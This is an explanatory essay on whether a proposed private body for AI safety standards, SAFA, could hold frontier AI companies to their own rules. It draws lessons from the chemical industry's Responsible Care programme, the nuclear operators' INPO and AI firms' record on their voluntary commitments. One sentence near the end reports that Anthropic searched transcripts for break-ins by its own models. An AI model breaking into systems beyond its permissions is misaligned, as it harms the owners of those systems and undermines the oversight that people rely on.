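These are reasons to let the industry write the rules, but they also apply to a body with a government supervisor. The argument for doing without a supervisor is that none is available. The White House's draft order stalled, and Trump and other opponents of regulation say that new restrictions would give China the upper hand, according to Geo News' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026). If these opponents prevail in Washington for now, SAFA's founders can either start a private body or wait for a government that doesn't want to supervise one.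 That is a good reason to start, but it doesn't show that the companies will keep the rules they write.

### What Gates and Clegg object to

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, told NBC in an interview broadcast on 27 September that "no one thinks self-regulation is enough". He said politicians and law enforcement had to help decide on safeguards and monitoring, and "that has to be a required thing". He wanted Congress to pass a law and didn't expect safeguards to hold the industry back much. He was open to a "kill switch" that would let federal authorities halt a model, but thought it would not be enough by itself.

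Nick Clegg, formerly Meta's president of global affairs, had similarly said in Amsterdam on 24 September, the day the SAFA plan became public, that AI companies could not go on marking their own homework for another 10 or 20 years (Constantin, 2026, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*). He expects public hostility to AI, already visible in cancelled American data centres, to grow unless the same minimum standards of transparency, testing and accountability apply to everybody.

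Clegg doesn't favor heavy regulation. In the same talk he called the EU AI Act "a dog's dinner", and he doesn't think the minimum standards necessarily have to include tests before release. He objects to self-regulation mainly because he expects voters not to put up with it for long. That objection leaves open whether self-regulation works in the meantime. Neither he nor Gates is reported to have mentioned SAFA.

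Senator Bernie Sanders told an AI safety event in Washington that technology leaders could not be trusted to honour pledges to slow down or set standards, and he called for binding international rules, eNCA reported. Even a company that sincerely wants a rule can have a reason to break it.

### Why a company might break a rule it wants

Two developers, A and B, have agreed to test every new model for 60 days before release. Each can keep the agreement or quietly skip most of the testing. The invented figures below give each developer's profit on one release in millions of dollars, with A's profit first.

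| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 100, 100 | 40, 140 |
| **A skips** | 140, 40 | 70, 70 |

If B tests, A earns 140 by skipping and only 100 by testing. If B skips, A earns 70 by skipping and only 40 by testing. Whatever B does, A makes more money by skipping, and the same is true for B. So both skip and earn 70, although each would have earned 100 if both had tested.

A large enough penalty changes the result. A developer gains at most $40 million by skipping, so the expected penalty must exceed that. If auditors catch half of all breaches, the fine must be more than $80 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would make almost no difference.

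But the companies will release many models, which gives them another reason to keep the agreement. Suppose A breaks it and B responds by skipping its own tests from then on. A gains 40 once and then loses 30 on every later release, so by the second release after the breach it is worse off than if it had kept its word. Two rivals that expect to compete for years can therefore sustain an agreement without a regulator, as long as each finds out quickly what the other has done. If B needs three releases to notice, A is 120 ahead by then, and it takes five more releases before A is worse off for cheating. Audits would help even without fines, because they would reveal breaches sooner.

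Retaliation stops working if A believes one big lead will decide the race, since A then has little reason to care about later releases. It also does nothing about a third developer that never joined, which would take customers from A and B even while both kept their promise.

*The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three problems with self-regulation: free riding, moral hazard and adverse selection. A free rider benefits from the industry's good name without doing its share of the work. Moral hazard arises when a company adopts a code and then makes less effort because the code protects it from criticism. Adverse selection occurs when the companies with the most to hide are the most eager to join. All three could affect SAFA, and there is good data on how they affected the chemical industry.

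### Twelve years of Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices.

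The codes listed areas for companies to work on but set no targets. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could in theory comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the form, which nobody outside the company had to check. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

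*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the programme's members with other chemical firms, using the emissions that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

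King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by the size of spill that requires emergency action, because a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so each pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what was normal for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

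Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as adverse selection would predict. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, but this result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a test that depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, but none of their analyses found that it helped.

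Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the same period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement that the programme had not caused. After 1990, firms outside the programme improved faster than its members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned critics' attention to those outside firms. They also describe membership as a potential "smoke screen", because it gives careful and careless companies the same label and makes them harder to tell apart.

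Their study's models explained little of the variation in firms' progress. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully than other firms did, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study measured routine pollution, while SAFA's rules would mostly concern rare accidents.

Two economists later did more to separate the programme's effect from the fact that dirtier firms chose to join. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They predicted membership from facts that should not directly affect a plant's pollution, such as whether its owner had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so members' plants were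 more than three years behind. This looks like moral hazard, although long-standing members of the association may have differed from other firms in ways the method did not account for.

The industry did tighten the programme. Its representative told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now had third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Neither of the two studies covers this stricter version, so they are evidence only against industry codes that nobody checks.

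### Why nuclear operators did better

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other operators. It grades the plants, and the operators' chief executives learn in private how theirs compare.

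In a detailed study published in 1994, the political scientist Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Emergency shutdowns and other serious events became much rarer. But federal safety rules also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement INPO caused.

King and Lenox used Rees's work to explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care. INPO had fewer members, and government regulation limited competition between them. An electricity company with a local monopoly lost few customers if it spent longer on safety, so it gained little extra profit by skipping a test. INPO also had what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which is the federal agency that licenses reactors. INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases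 the NRC ordered a shutdown.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the NRC's power mattered. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that its senior managers were at fault, and the top executives left. The owner made those changes only after the shutdown had begun to cost it money.

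Insurers added a smaller incentive. The operators' own mutual insurance company requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Ordinary liability insurance gives a weaker incentive because insurers struggle to cover catastrophes. Thomas points out that insurance and direct regulation had both failed to prevent Three Mile Island. He also notes that the entire pool of private nuclear insurers offers only $500 million of cover, less than one commercial aircraft carries. A federal law makes all reactor operators share the cost of larger accidents, so each has a financial reason to worry about the worst-run plant.

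Like the nuclear operators, AI companies could all face stricter laws after an accident at one of them. Chemical companies were in the same position after Bhopal, but the shared risk was not enough. King and Lenox argue that those companies were protecting a shared reputation, which a trade association can do by influencing public opinion without solving the underlying problem. SAFA's founders are also under pressure from public fear of AI, and they could respond with better safeguards or with better publicity, which costs less.

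### Does a threat make companies behave?

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested the regulator's role more directly in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), which examined American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants that had committed to regulating themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of punishment, and much less likely if they had a poor record of obeying the law.

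Close inspection probably helped because companies that volunteer often intend to keep their commitments, and regular inspection keeps their managers' attention on the subject. Explicit threats did not help, probably because a company that makes a promise to escape a penalty has what it wanted once it has promised.

These findings are fairly encouraging about SAFA's founders, who reportedly began their talks before the White House told them to agree on standards, but less so about companies that might join later because a customer or official insisted. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace ordinary enforcement, and the inspectors in their study worked for the government.

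### What AI companies have done with their promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues scored all 16 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), using only what the companies had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies scored lowest on their promise to protect model weights from theft, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 getting zero.

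A company with a zero may still guard its weights well and publish nothing about it. But outsiders can't tell it from a company that leaves its weights unprotected, so the smoke screen that King and Lenox described in the chemical industry exists here too.

Some companies have failed to keep even simple promises. The Seoul signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By METR's count, eight of the 20 missed that deadline.

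The Future of Life Institute graded eight companies on 35 indicators in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower. The grades reflect the institute's view of what a safe company should do, so a low grade doesn't always mean a company broke a promise. They suggest that SAFA's founders would start with better safety practices than most of the companies they hope to influence.

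Even so, each of the three founders has weakened or missed a commitment of its own:

- **Google** had promised the White House that it would publish a report with every significant new public model. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, and a short report followed about three weeks later. Google had labelled the first version experimental. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises.
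- **OpenAI** cut the time it spent on safety tests before release, which Thomas attributes to competition. In April 2025 it also gave itself the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In terms of the payoff table, OpenAI was promising to test only for as long as its rivals did.
- **Anthropic** dropped a safety guarantee for new models in early 2026. It explained that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

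OpenAI and Anthropic announced their new policies, and critics could object only because the companies had written down the old ones. That is a benefit of voluntary frameworks. But none of the three companies is known to have been penalized, and two of them cited their competitors as the reason for the change.

Companies have also kept some promises that cost them money. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, under its own policy, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. This year it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for break-ins by its models and published embarrassing results. Neither step stopped it from selling a model. Most of the promises that companies broke or weakened could have delayed a release, and SAFA would need its members to keep promises of that kind.

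### How SAFA's design compares

The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* gives King's account of what successful programmes have in common. They discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and they evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties. They also have forums where members can negotiate new rules as conditions change. SAFA would probably do well on this last point, since a small group of technical companies can revise a standard quickly. The table compares SAFA with the two older programmes on the other points.

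| Condition | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | Pressure from other chief executives, higher premiums, reports to the NRC | Not set out |
| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves | Teams visit each plant about every two years | Certified outside auditors; their access is undecided |
| Published results | The EPA published emissions | Grades stay private, but executives and the insurer see them | Not reported |
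| Regulator in reserve | The EPA enforced pollution laws but not the codes | The NRC can close a plant | No supervisor; some state and EU laws overlap |

SAFA's plan for inspection is better than the original Responsible Care's because it includes auditors from outside the companies. These auditors would need to visit much more often than INPO's teams do, because a developer can release several models in two years, and the payoff example showed how much a company gains from each release before anyone notices a breach. The companies would also have to give up choosing their own auditors, or SAFA would have the same conflict of interest as the credit-rating agencies.

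SAFA's largest gap is sanctions, because it has no statute like the one that makes expulsion from FINRA so serious. King and Lenox suspect that "informed outsiders" have to impose the penalties, since companies may use them to gain an advantage over a competitor, and antitrust law limits what a trade association can do. SAFA's members could partly solve this by each depositing, say, $100 million, which an independent panel could take from a company that broke a rule. If auditors caught half of all breaches, the expected loss from a breach would be $50 million, enough to make testing the better choice in the invented example.

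INPO's success shows that a programme can work without publishing its results if someone with power sees them. SAFA would have no equivalent of the NRC to inform, so it would need to publish more than INPO did. King and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because federal law made factories publish their emissions. No law makes AI companies publish most of their near misses, so researchers could study SAFA in the same way only if its members released the data.

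SAFA's lack of a government supervisor matters less than it may seem, because INPO has no formal government supervisor either. INPO's advantage was that a federal agency already had power over the same plants and could act on what INPO found. The US government showed in June, with Anthropic's models, that it can get a frontier model withdrawn. But SAFA has no agreed way to alert the government to a serious breach. The founders could agree in advance that SAFA will report to CAISI any dangerous failure that a member refuses to fix, and will also report it to California's attorney general if the company has broken its published framework.
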